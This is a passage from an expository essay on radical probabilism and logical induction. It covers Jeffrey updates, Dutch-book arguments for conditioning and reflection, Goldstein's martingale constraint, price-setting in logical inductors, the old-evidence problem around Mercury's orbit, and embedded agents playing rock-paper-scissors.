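One of Demski's readers suggested representing virtual evidence as an ordinary event and conditioning on that. Demski agreed that an agent could do so, but pointed out that it would have to settle on the likelihoods first. Conditioning, by contrast, is supposed to derive the change in an agent's probabilities from opinions it already holds. Someone could likewise compare two days of MarketMaker's prices and invent evidence to account for the change, but the algorithm used no such evidence in its daily search for prices.

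The reply works better when the richer evidence is something the agent could have considered in advance. In Yablo's example with one sighting, "the left-hand coin landed heads" is an ordinary proposition with probability 1/2. Conditioning on it gives Yablo's answer, a probability of 1/2 that both coins landed heads. The same is true of the red lamp, where the observer can work out the right response before looking.

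Yablo objects that the evidence in such redescriptions would usually be bafflingly complex, and that people can often make up a suitable story once they know the answer. He wants an update rule that helps people manage their own beliefs. His objection is more convincing for the two glimpses, where the evidence would have to include how the coins looked and the time between glimpses. Few people have a prior probability for each combination of such details.

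David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis) recommended conditioning only for "a severely idealized, superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence, and thought that Jeffrey's advice suited fallible people. Huttegger uses the theorem to narrow the gap between the two, since a person who makes a Jeffrey update may have an ideal counterpart who reaches the same beliefs by conditioning. Brian Skyrms had similarly suggested that an engineer may see no conditioning when a program's probabilities shift, even though at the level of machine code the program is conditioning on propositions that the engineer cannot see.

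Huttegger also proves that a redescription covering every possible result of an update must meet a stricter condition. The present probabilities must be a weighted average of the possible later ones. Someone who gives green a probability of 0.3 and will move to either 0.7 or 0.1 can meet this condition for green, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Someone who will move to either 0.7 or 0.6 cannot, because both numbers are above 0.3. Huttegger takes such a failure as a sign that the agent is not responding to anything it has learned.

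Dietrich, List and Bradley treat Bayes's rule as one member of a larger family of rules for revising beliefs. In his paper on Jeffrey, Bradley argues that none of the conditioning methods is a valid rule of inference, because a change in one belief can give a person good reason to change a conditional belief as well. He calls the methods tools in the "art of judgment". The examples fit this view, since the same Jeffrey formula gives the right answer about the sock and the wrong one about the lamp. Someone has to judge whether rigidity holds before using it. An agent that fixes its response in advance has less freedom, because a bookie who knows the plan can exploit the agent unless the plan is rigid.

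## What constrains a change of mind when no update rule is fixed

David Lewis argued for conditioning by showing that a bookie can exploit an agent that plans to change its beliefs in any other way. Paul Teller first reported the argument in 1973. A radical probabilist can accept it for agents that plan how they will change their beliefs, but an agent that doesn't know how it will respond to an experience needs some other standard.

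### The Dutch book for conditioning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example with small stakes. An agent is about to learn whether T is true. It gives T a probability of 0.2 and "S and T" a probability of 0.1, so its probability for S given T is 0.5. But if it learns T, it will move S to 0.6. The bookie makes up to three trades:

1. Before the agent learns anything, the bookie sells it a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if T is true.
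2. At the same time, the bookie buys a $1 ticket on S from the agent for 50 cents. They agree to cancel this trade if T is false.
3. If T is true, the bookie sells the agent a $1 ticket on S at its new price of 60 cents.

If T is false, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first ticket. If T is true, it gains 8 cents on that ticket but loses 10 cents by selling S for 50 cents and buying it back for 60, whether or not S is true. Either way it loses 2 cents, which is P(T) multiplied by the gap between 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent were planning to lower its probability for S to 0.4 instead, the bookie would reverse the second and third trades and win the same amount.

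Two ordinary bets can reproduce the cancellation clause. The agent could sell a $1 ticket on "S and T" for 10 cents and a 50-cent ticket on "not T" for 40 cents. It would receive 50 cents in total and have to return it if T were false.

The argument assumes that the agent will trade at its own probabilities both before and after it learns about T. As Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, it also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Without this second assumption, agents that don't condition can be safe from Dutch books.

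In the three-door puzzle from game shows, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The agent picks door 1, and a host who knows where the prize is opens one of the other two doors to show that it is empty. The agent learns either "the prize is not behind door 2" or "the prize is not behind door 3", and both are true if the prize is behind door 1. Conditioning on either one raises the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can therefore pay the agent 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the prize is behind door 1, then sell it back for 50 cents once the host has opened a door. An agent that stays at 1/3 avoids this loss. Conditioning on "the host opened door 3" also gives 1/3, provided the host chooses at random when both of the other doors are empty.

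### What the bookie has to know

Van Fraassen identified the premise that matters most to radical probabilism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the bookie has a winning strategy only if the agent commits in advance to a particular departure from conditioning. Suppose the bookie expects the agent to move its probability for S to 0.6 and makes the first two trades, but the agent moves it to 0.4 instead. If T is true and the agent buys S back at 40 cents, it comes out 18 cents ahead.

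Skyrms's *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993) accordingly treats Lewis's result as being about a strategy for updating, not about a pair of beliefs held at different times. An agent that learns T and changes its probability for S to 0.6 without having planned to has not given any bookie a guaranteed profit.

The bookie can sometimes win even if the agent isn't certain of its plan, as long as the agent gives a definite probability to departing from conditioning in a particular way. The bookie can then add a side bet that wins if the agent does something else. But Lewis's argument gives no reason why an agent must have such a probability.

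Scientists running an experiment often know what they might observe and how they would respond. In *Selected Papers on Epistemology*, van Fraassen accepts conditioning as the correct procedure under special conditions. He thinks scientific experiments can meet these conditions, but calls them "hardly universal".

One of Demski's readers pointed out that a computer program's code and inputs fix all its later beliefs, so a bookie with enough computing power could work out the update rule even if the program itself couldn't. Demski replied that in the traditional argument the bookie knows the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones, and conceded that this makes little sense if someone could compute the future beliefs from the present ones. He prefers to limit the bettors' computing time, as logical induction does.

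### Today's probability as an average of tomorrow's

A bookie can enforce one constraint without knowing how the agent will change its mind. Suppose the agent gives X a probability of 0.6 today and thinks tomorrow's probability is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. The expected value of tomorrow's probability is 0.5, so the agent considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays tomorrow's probability in dollars.

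Today the bookie sells the agent a ticket on X for 60 cents and buys the other ticket from it for 50 cents. Tomorrow the bookie buys back the ticket on X at the agent's new price. If that price is 70 cents, the bookie pays 70 cents for X and collects 70 cents on the other ticket. If it is 30 cents, the bookie pays and collects 30 cents. The bookie keeps the original 10 cents either way, and would keep it at any other price too. If the expected value were above 0.6, the bookie would make the opposite trades. The agent is safe from this bookie only if

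today's P(X) = the expected value, today, of tomorrow's P(X).

Michael Goldstein published this result in 1983 in "The Prevision of a Prevision". "Prevision" was de Finetti's word for a person's fair price for an uncertain quantity. The result assumes that the person has a price today for their own later price and will trade at both prices, but it doesn't assume a rule for getting from one to the other.

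Conditioning is a special case. In the example with S and T, let q be the probability that the agent will give S if it learns T. Its later probability for "S and T" will be q if T is true and 0 if T is false, so the expected value is 0.2 × q. This must equal today's probability of 0.1, so q must be 0.5. The agent's plan to use 0.6 makes the expected value 0.12, which is too high by 0.02, and this matches the 2 cents that the bookie won.

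If the agent doesn't know how it will respond to T, the same equation requires only that its possible responses average 0.5. It might think itself equally likely to end up at 0.4 or 0.6. Today's conditional probability then fixes the expected value of the agent's later opinion, but not the opinion itself.

The equation concerns what the agent expects today, so no single change of belief can violate it. Someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight may move "it's green" from 0.3 to 0.7, or even to 0.99. But they can't confidently predict a large rise in advance. If P(green) is 0.3 today, the chance that it will be 0.9 or more tomorrow is at most 1/3, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.3.

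The constraint extends to any number of days. An agent's successive probabilities for X must form a martingale according to its current beliefs, meaning that after any history, the expected next probability equals the latest one. To see why, suppose the agent gives a 20% chance to a history that ends with X at 0.6 on day 5, and expects X to average 0.5 on day 6 after that history. If the history occurs, a ticket pays its holder the amount the price falls from day 5 to day 6, or charges the holder the amount it rises. Today the agent values this ticket at 20% of 10 cents, or 2 cents.

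The bookie sells the agent this ticket. If the history occurs, the bookie sells the agent X on day 5 and buys it back on day 6, and the profit exactly covers the payment on the ticket. If the history doesn't occur, the bookie owes nothing. Either way, the bookie keeps 2 cents.

### Skyrms's argument from arbitrage

Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the constraint from the theory of arbitrage, which studies trades that make money without risk. In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for $3, to be delivered tomorrow, then buy two apples for $2 and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow an apple will be worth at least as much as an orange, so the trader can exchange one apple for the orange owed and keep the other apple.

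By a standard theorem in finance, such a trade exists unless today's list of prices is a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with no negative weights. If one of the goods is a dollar bill, whose price stays the same, the weights must add up to 1. For tickets, ruling out such a trade therefore requires today's probabilities to be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible ones. Huttegger placed the same condition on redescribing updates as conditioning.

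Skyrms derives the laws of probability for an agent's beliefs at one time, rather than assuming them, by adding the assumption that the agent learns the truth tomorrow. Suppose p and q can't both be true, and the market trades $1 tickets on p, on q and on "p or q". Tomorrow the three prices will be 1, 0 and 1, or 0, 1 and 1, or all zero. In each case the third price is the sum of the first two, so the same is true of any weighted average of these cases, including today's prices.

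He considers this assumption much stronger than anything earlier in the argument, since we may never learn whether a statement is true, whereas we will know tomorrow's price for it tomorrow. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, no proof will settle a ticket on it, but the agent can still settle a ticket on tomorrow's probability for it. The 10-cent trade therefore works for undecidable sentences too.

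Van Fraassen's reflection principle follows if the agent will know tomorrow what its probabilities are then. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for p is 0.7, and a second pays $1 if p is true and tomorrow's probability for it is 0.7. Tomorrow, either both tickets will be worthless or the first will be worth $1 and the second 70 cents. Today, the second must therefore cost 70% as much as the first. This means the agent's present probability for p, given that tomorrow's will be 0.7, is 0.7. Averaging over all the possible values of tomorrow's probability gives Goldstein's equation.

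Skyrms obtains Jeffrey's rule in a similar way. Suppose q has probability 0.9 given p and 0.2 given not-p. By tomorrow the agent will have some inconclusive evidence about p, and the day after it will learn whether p is true. If it learns nothing else, its probability for q will end up at 0.9 or 0.2. So if p has probability 0.6 tomorrow, q must have probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, which is what a Jeffrey update gives. The argument doesn't apply to the cloth under a lamp that may be red, because how the cloth looks is also evidence about the lamp.

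Rigidity alone doesn't protect an agent from exploitation, either. If the agent gives p probability 0.5 today and is sure it will give p 0.6 or 0.7 tomorrow, a bookie can profit even if every conditional probability stays the same.

### Convergence, by the agent's own lights

Coherence over time also requires the agent to be certain that its probability for X will settle down. Take the trader from the convergence theorem for logical inductors, who buys one share of X at 40 cents or less and sells it at 60 cents or more. If the prices form a martingale, the trader's expected profit is zero. Each completed round earns at least 20 cents, and a share left over at the end loses at most 40 cents, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most two. The same reasoning gives a finite bound for any other pair of prices, so the agent must be certain that its probability will not swing between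 any two values forever.

The last step, from any finite number of days to infinitely many, uses countable additivity, which extends the addition of probabilities to infinite lists of mutually exclusive possibilities. A bookie would need infinitely many bets to exploit someone who violates this rule, and both de Finetti and Savage rejected it as a requirement of rationality. It forbids, for example, considering all the whole numbers equally likely. According to Skyrms, Sandy Zabell's "It All Adds Up" (2002) recovers a version of the convergence result when the agent faces only finitely many bets at a time, using an assumption weaker than countable additivity but stronger than the ordinary addition rule.

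An agent can be wrongly certain that its beliefs will converge. The agent that allowed a coin only two possible biases, 1/3 and 2/3, updates by conditioning, so its probabilities form a martingale under its own prior and it is sure that they will converge. If the coin is fair, they never do. The agent is still sure of convergence because it gave probability zero to the sequences of tosses that a fair coin produces.

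A logical inductor's prices converge whether or not it expects them to, because it must withstand traders who buy low and sell high. Demski agreed with a reader that such a trader isn't a proper bookie in the traditional argument, since the price may never recover and the trader may be stuck with a losing ticket.

### Later beliefs that nobody should trust

The 10-cent trade works whatever causes the agent's beliefs to change, and this is a serious problem for the reflection principle. In an example by David Christensen, someone has just taken LSQ, a drug that in an hour will make him believe he can fly. The drug has no other effect on his mind and doesn't enable him to fly. Suppose he gives "I can fly" a probability of 1% now and will give it 99% in an hour. A bookie can buy a ticket on the claim from him now for 1 cent and sell it back to him then for 99 cents. He could protect himself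 by becoming confident now that he can fly, but that would be absurd.

William Talbott gives an example that involves only ordinary forgetting. A woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will put only a 10% probability on having eaten spaghetti that night. If a bookie sells her a ticket now for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti, and buys it back a year later for 10 cents, she loses 89 cents whatever she ate. Demski makes a similar point about a pill that would make people confident of X regardless of the facts. Knowing that they are about to swallow it gives them no reason to believe X.

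Christensen concluded that bets made at different times don't reveal irrational inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this would also excuse agents that plan to violate conditioning. Christopher Hitchcock proposed instead that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookie needs no information that the agent lacks. His proposal excuses the woman who forgets her spaghetti dinner, because she has presumably forgotten the first bet too, while the bookie remembers it. It doesn't excuse the victim of LSQ, because LSQ leaves the victim's memory intact.

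Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that van Fraassen's argument for reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent that conditions but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while an agent that updates by any rule other than conditioning still does. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that bets expose incoherence only if they lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Paying 55 cents each for $1 bets on "heads" and "not heads" loses money whatever "heads" means. The bets against someone who violates reflection guarantee a loss only if "my probability tomorrow" refers to the price at which that person will trade. On Mahtani's test, the argument for the laws of probability succeeds and the one for reflection fails, while the status of conditioning remains open.

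These replies show that violating reflection isn't a logical error like overpricing bets on both sides of a coin, but the person on LSQ still loses 98 cents if they take the bets. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes the problem better by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt and classing violations of reflection as self-doubt. The person on LSQ rightly expects to make a foolish trade later. The sensible remedy is to keep their present beliefs and give their wallet to a friend for a few hours.

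Critics of the reflection principle cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied by defending a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books.

### Trusting a process

Demski's own reply is that a radical probabilist trusts a good process of reasoning, and accepts in advance what it will conclude, rather than trusting whatever they happen to believe next. Thinking a problem over may be such a process, unlike swallowing a pill. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski admitted that it doesn't. He called it the sensible interpretation of the axioms and said the idea needed more work.

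The admission matters because the axioms don't determine which processes are good. The reader wondered whether a radical probabilist could have standards so loose that they trusted every change in their beliefs, including one caused by a pill. The betting argument doesn't rule this out. Someone who took the pill's effect as evidence for X would still satisfy the reflection principle.

The principle still constrains people somewhat once they have decided which processes to trust, because they can't consistently trust a process and also expect it to move their beliefs in a known direction. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to the claim that a program halts, and expects an hour's thought to bring them to 0.8 on average. If they trust that hour of thinking, they should move to 0.8 now. They can also stay at 0.6, but then they are treating the hour's thinking as biased.

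The same test applies to trusting somebody else. One reasoner fully trusts another about X if its probability for X, given that the other's probability for X is y, is also y. In Talbott's example, the woman who ate spaghetti will later have lost evidence she has now. In Christensen's, the man on LSQ will keep his evidence but misjudge it. These examples suggest that another reasoner deserves full trust if it has all of one's own evidence and handles it at least as well. But each reasoner has to judge by its own standards whether the other is handling the evidence well.

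Logical inductors make the question more precise. By the self-trust theorem, an inductor learns to trust the later prices that its own algorithm defines. Demski points out that this trust doesn't extend to whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, because a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation. The cosmic ray corresponds to the pill. The inductor can treat its later prices differently from the computer's output because the prices have a mathematical definition. People have no such definition of their own reasoning. Another reader observed that people and inductors both depend on outside influences, and asked how to tell which ones are corrupting. A logical inductor avoids this question by accepting as true everything its deductive process releases.

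Demski first suggested that an inductor would regard any process meeting the logical induction criterion as a good one, then corrected himself. Two inductors need not trust each other, even if one has been thinking for much longer. He believes they eventually have reason to trust each other about empirical matters on which they get enough feedback, though he bases this on an unpublished theorem. When proofs keep arriving, each can also compare the other's record with its own.

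For undecidable sentences there is no such record. The criterion allows one inductor's price for "PA is consistent" to settle at 90 cents and another's at 40. Each could calculate the other's price as accurately as it liked, but neither would have a reason to defer, because PA will never prove or refute the sentence.

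## Changes of belief that come from computation alone

Jeffrey allowed people to change their minds without an observation, but he did not explain what produces such a change. Demski compares Jeffrey's account to a description of a particle drifting in a fluid that leaves out the fluid. Logical induction gives one possible explanation. Each day, the known logical induction algorithm combines its traders' formulas, which give the amounts each trader would buy and sell at any prices. Its price-setting subroutine, MarketMaker, then searches for prices at which the combined trades could make almost no profit. These prices are the reasoner's new beliefs.

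### A day with no relevant proofs

Let φ be "this program prints 6" and ψ be "this program prints an even number", where the program will take years to finish. On day 1,000, most of the traders trading φ value it at 80 cents. Together they buy 8(0.8 − p) shares of φ at a price of p dollars. Another trader records how often claims priced near 80 cents turn out to be true. Its record suggests that the market underprices them, but it has had time to check only a few, so it buys just 2(0.9 − p) shares. The orders add up to 8.2 − 10p, which is zero when φ costs 82 cents. Suppose ψ costs 83 cents.

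On day 1,001, the deductive process releases nothing about the program, but the record-keeping trader finishes checking a backlog of old proofs and finds that 90% of the claims were true. Its past profits leave room in its budget, so it quadruples its order to 8(0.9 − p). The orders for φ now add up to 13.6 − 16p, which is zero at a price of 85 cents.

At that price φ would cost more than ψ. Another trader, using the fact that 6 is even, sells 72d shares of φ and buys 72d shares of ψ whenever φ costs d dollars more than ψ. Suppose everyone else's orders for ψ add up to 16(0.83 − q) shares when ψ costs q dollars. The orders for each sentence then sum to zero when φ costs 84.1 cents and ψ costs 83.9 cents.

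Both prices have risen, although nobody has run the program or proved anything about it. The only new step was counting proofs that the reasoner already had on day 1,000, so a defender of conditioning can't call those proofs new evidence. The new prices also break the laws of probability slightly, because φ costs 0.2 cents more than ψ even though φ implies ψ. If the trader that compares the two prices placed larger orders, the gap would shrink.

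### Labelling a change and computing it

Demski accepts that someone can describe such a change afterwards as virtual evidence. The rise from 82 to 84.1 cents multiplies the odds on φ by about 1.16. But as with the candlelit cloth, that ratio is calculated from the new probability, so nobody could have used it to find that probability. The description may also not fit exactly, because if the old beliefs gave no probability to the program printing 6 without printing an even number, no likelihood ratios could make φ more probable than ψ.

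Perhaps the reasoner could instead condition on the traders' orders. Demski objects that the orders may be compatible with several different sets of prices. Suppose some traders follow trends, buying more as a price rises, and the total order for a sentence χ is

100(p − 0.2)(0.6 − p)(p − 0.8)

shares. This is zero at 20, 60 and 80 cents, and MarketMaker chooses whichever acceptable price its search reaches first. A reasoner that knew the orders but not the result of the search might consider 20 and 80 cents equally likely and adopt their average, 50 cents. At that price the traders would sell 0.9 shares, and they would gain 45 cents if χ were false. The average is therefore a bad price, even though both of the prices that went into it are acceptable.

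Small changes in the orders can also cause large changes in price. Suppose another trader places an order to buy χ whose size doesn't depend on the price, and makes it slightly larger each day, while MarketMaker always picks the lowest acceptable price. The price rises gradually from 20 cents to about 36 cents. When the order passes about 1.7 shares, the traders' orders no longer balance at any low price, and the price jumps to about 89 cents. With conditioning, by contrast, a slight change in the strength of the evidence changes the resulting beliefs only slightly.

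The reasoner could avoid the ambiguity by conditioning on the result of the search. By the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor's price for φ, given that tomorrow's price will be about 84 cents, is roughly 84 cents in the long run. But the reasoner must complete tomorrow's search to learn tomorrow's price, and then it has nothing left to calculate. Demski's argument convincingly describes the known algorithm, but it doesn't show that every good method for logical uncertainty must work this way. The defender of conditioning in his dialogue still hopes for one that works differently.

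### The two theories compared

The table compares logical induction with the version of radical probabilism in Demski's essay, which keeps the laws of probability but drops conditioning. Jeffrey may have required even less. Demski's impression is that Jeffrey didn't think agents had to be able to state their probabilities.

| | Radical probabilism | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of probability at one time | Hold exactly | Hold exactly only in the limit |
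| Evidence | Need not be certain | Proofs are certain, but prices can also move without them |
| Bettors who count | Bookies who know the agent's present beliefs and are sure to win | Efficiently computable traders with limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains |
| Method for finding new beliefs | None | An algorithm, though a very slow one |

Logical induction treats evidence more traditionally than radical probabilism does. Once the deductive process releases a sentence, that sentence is true in every allowed world from then on. If the process released a false sentence, the reasoner would have no way under the definition to take it back. Jeffrey objected to this kind of certainty in the case of perception.

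Demski has since suggested a way to soften it. He treats the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence at any price below $1. Other traders could then provide weaker evidence by spending only a limited amount, or by buying a claim only when its price falls below 5 cents. The deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses a position, so it only moves money from the traders who were wrong to those who were right. Two traders with unlimited money could cause trouble if they disagreed, and Demski leaves open which other traders could safely have it.

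### Where convergence and calibration come from

Demski's essay presents convergence and calibration as advantages of radical probabilism over conditioning. In the discussion of a later essay, a reader objected that his arguments for these advantages depend on logical induction. If radical probabilism generalizes the traditional view, it allows everything that view allows, so the reader asked how it could guarantee something that the traditional view does not.

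The agent that considers only two possible biases for a coin, 1/3 and 2/3, shows why this is a good objection. It obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning, so a radical probabilist has no grounds for calling it irrational. Yet if the coin is fair, the agent's beliefs never settle and are badly calibrated. Whenever heads are ahead of tails by ten or more, the agent gives heads a probability of about 67% on the next toss, but in the long run only half of those tosses land heads.

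A trader could sell the agent a $1 ticket on heads for about 67 cents on each of these occasions, gaining an average of 17 cents per ticket. The trader can't be sure of a profit, because the coin might favour heads, so the trader isn't a bookie in the traditional sense. The logical induction criterion rules the agent out anyway, because it doesn't require a guaranteed profit.

Radical probabilists can also argue for convergence from the martingale property that Skyrms derived. *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) applies convergence theorems for martingales to coherent changes of belief. But these theorems only show that a coherent agent is certain its beliefs will converge, and the agent with the two-bias coin is wrongly certain of that.

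Demski conceded that radical probabilism is not purely a generalization. He also conceded that he had been inconsistent, having moved between several versions of the view in his essay without saying so. Some versions treat what an agent could have known as given, while logical induction specifies it by limiting the bettors' computing time. He agreed that convergence and calibration require conditions beyond the laws of probability.

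The reader then questioned whether betting is needed. If we must first find out what a reasoner with limited time can know, we could judge reasoners by that standard without considering bookies. Demski replied that in practice the criterion came first and the algorithm followed soon afterwards, and that without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would be an unconnected list. The second point is stronger, because a single ban on exploitation implies convergence, calibration and the early learning of theorems.

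The guarantees come from the stricter standard, which requires a reasoner to withstand traders. Giving up conditioning doesn't make a reasoner better calibrated, but it matters because some reasoners that condition cannot meet that standard. Demski's trolled agents, for example, condition a computable prior on theorems, and a trader could profit from their endless swings in belief. A reasoner that has to withstand such traders, whatever the order of the proofs, needs another way to update.

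### Facts that arrive in no fixed order

Solomonoff's prior predicts a sequence one bit at a time. People usually judge such a predictor by the probability it gives each bit just before seeing it. Proofs don't always reveal one bit at a time, in order. A mathematician may settle the millionth claim on a list before the tenth, or prove only that a certain digit of pi is a 7 or an 8, which doesn't reveal the value of any single bit.

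The usual scoring method can also give an almost perfect score to a forecaster that ignores all evidence short of a proof or refutation. Such a forecaster could run the deductive process one day ahead, giving every sentence a probability of 50% until the day before the process proves or refutes it, and then giving the correct answer 99.9%. If we score only this last forecast, its log loss is about 0.001 per sentence. But if someone asks on day 100 about a claim whose proof will appear on day 10³⁰, the forecaster answers 50%, even if the claim belongs to a long list of similar claims that have all turned out to be true.

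Demski doubts that adding up the log loss for every sentence on every day would give a useful score. A claim that stayed open for 10³⁰ days would outweigh all the claims mathematicians settle this year, and a claim that PA can't decide would never get a score.

Traders can buy and sell on any day, so a betting test doesn't require anyone to choose when to score the forecaster. This forecaster fails the logical induction criterion because the trader from the provability induction theorem can keep buying shares in theorems from it at 50 cents each, long before the proofs appear.

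Early probabilities would also help the cooperating programs that Levine describes. Some of these treat a very likely statement the same as a very unlikely one if they can't prove either within a fixed limit. A logical inductor could distinguish the two while the search for proofs continues.

For data in a fixed order, information theory connects good prediction with good compression, since a program that predicts a file well can also be used to store it in less space. But Demski knows of no comparably useful theory for facts that can arrive in any order.

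### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit. Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) According to *When effective theories predict* (2011), the astronomer Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing shift from general relativity, and scientists took this as strong support for his theory. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) explains that astronomers had by then known of the anomaly for a little over half a century, not for hundreds of years as Garrabrant and colleagues say.

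The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that conditioning cannot account for this support, a difficulty known as the problem of old evidence. Let T be general relativity and E the observed shift. By 1915 astronomers were already certain of E, so P(E) was 1 and P(T given E) was the same as P(T). Conditioning on E therefore could not make T more probable.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that there was never a problem, because a proper analysis compares the probability of E under each theory. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) compares general relativity with Newton's theory plus a hidden planet in this way. General relativity predicts the shift without adjustable parameters, whereas a hidden planet's effect depends on its mass and orbit. Suppose the planet was equally likely to cause a shift of any whole number of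 arcseconds from 1 to 100. If general relativity makes a shift of 43 arcseconds certain, the observation favours it by 100 to 1.

That explains why E is good evidence for T, but not why anyone became more confident in T in 1915. The comparison requires the probability of E if T is true, which physicists did not know until Einstein did the calculation. Garber's proposal that scientists learn the logical fact that T entails E addresses the change in confidence.

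For example, let C be the claim that Einstein's equations give 43 arcseconds for Mercury. If they give any other figure, the observed shift refutes the theory, ignoring hidden planets and measurement errors. So the theory, T, can be true only if C is. Suppose that before doing the calculation, a physicist gives C a probability of 0.1 and T a probability of 0.05. Then P(T given C) is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so finding that C is true makes the theory ten times as probable. A logically omniscient physicist would learn nothing from the calculation, because they would already be certain of C.

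Philosophers still disagree about solutions like Garber's. *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) relaxes some of his assumptions. This version and a similar one by Jan Sprenger also cover theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's own solution for the sake of argument, but in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* he calls the newer ones either unsound or under-motivated. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no solution of this type can work. Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose instead, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. On their view, ruling out a hidden planet would have supported general relativity even though the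 43 arcseconds were already known.

A logical inductor can reproduce the physicist's change of mind. C is a mathematical claim, so it can cost 10 cents until a proof appears. Suppose T costs 5 cents and the inductor expects to settle C by some later day. If C is false, the price of T will fall to about zero. The inductor expects no net change in the price of T, so it must expect T to cost about 50 cents if C is true. The theorem behind this reasoning applies only in the long run and to lists of claims, so it doesn't guarantee that the price of general relativity would have risen in 1915.

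Scientists also have to think of the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence only in "a weak sense", by getting better at finding patterns in data they have already seen. In their algorithm, a new trader earns nothing for explaining old data, because the bets on those data are already settled. The 1,000th trader joins on day 1,000, and its copy with a $1 budget trades at 2^(−1001) of its normal size. That copy would have to double its money about 1,000 times on new bets to match the first trader's initial influence.

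Old data can still support a new theory through a trader that joined earlier and searches for theories itself. Such a trader can test each theory on the old data and bet on the predictions of those that fit. If it has already made money this way, it can bet heavily on a new theory as soon as it finds one. But the algorithm finds useful traders only by listing every efficient program. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this does little to explain how to invent scientific theories, which was the hard part of Einstein's work.

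## Modelling a world that contains the modeller

Before Einstein, no physicist could give general relativity any probability, because nobody had thought of it. A Bayesian agent that lacks the true hypothesis can't learn it by conditioning, which only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has. An embedded agent always has this problem to some degree, because it is too small to store a full description of its world. More memory would not always help, because in some worlds what is true depends on what the agent believes.

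### Two predictors play rock-paper-scissors

Suppose Emmy, the embedded agent, plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same abilities. Each tries to predict the other's move and play the move that beats it. If the opponent plays rock and Emmy predicts this, she plays paper. But an opponent that predicts paper plays scissors, not rock. Starting from paper or scissors leads to the same contradiction, so the two players can't both predict correctly. They also can't find the answer by simulating each other because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, each simulation would have to run the other, in an infinite loop.

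In most of machine learning, realizability is a consistent assumption even when it is false. In a game like this one, assuming that each player knows how the other will move leads to a contradiction. Game theorists avoid the contradiction with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Here, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. But the theory assumes that the players know the equilibrium, and doesn't explain how players who began with other beliefs would learn it.

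To learn the other's strategy by conditioning, each player needs a prior that gives that strategy some probability. Finding such priors is called the grain of truth problem. It is hard because the strategies depend on the priors. If Emmy adds a hypothesis about her opponent, she may play differently, and her opponent may then need a new hypothesis about her.

The defender of conditioning in Demski's dialogue replies that neither player needs to predict the other perfectly, and that each can come to treat the other's moves as random, the best hypothesis available. Jeffrey's character answers that an agent's hypotheses may not include a best one, as with the coin whose two possible biases were equally wrong.

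### What survives when every hypothesis is wrong

As in a market of Kelly bettors, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the agent's prior probability for h. This bound holds whatever produced the data, even if none of the hypotheses is true, because the agent's probability for the whole sequence of data is at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns to that sequence.

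If Emmy gives a prior of 1/1,000 to "my opponent's moves are random", her total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by more than 6.9, even over a million rounds. The hypothesis loses about 1.1 per round. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can use Solomonoff's prior without assuming that the world is computable. The agent predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in any world.

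Other guarantees fail without realizability. An agent's beliefs may never settle or become calibrated, and the agent may be badly wrong about averages, hidden quantities and what causes what.

An agent can predict individual outcomes well and still estimate their average badly. Suppose a machine pays $1 on almost every play, but pays $10 million once in a million plays. Its average payment is about $11. An agent whose best hypothesis puts the chance of the large prize at one in a billion expects about $1.01, so it undervalues the machine by a factor of about 11. Yet the agent predicts almost every payment correctly, and its average log loss is only about 0.000006 per play worse than that of the true hypothesis.

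### Traders as partial models

A trader can profit from a pattern without having a hypothesis about the rest of the world. For example, if a coin lands in runs of 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on, the probabilities given by a forecaster using Laplace's rule never converge. A trader can exploit this forecaster by betting that each toss will match the one before, without knowing when the runs end. It loses less than a dollar on the first toss of the third run, then gains about $41 over the rest of that run. Later runs bring larger gains, so a logical inductor can't keep making the forecaster's mistake.

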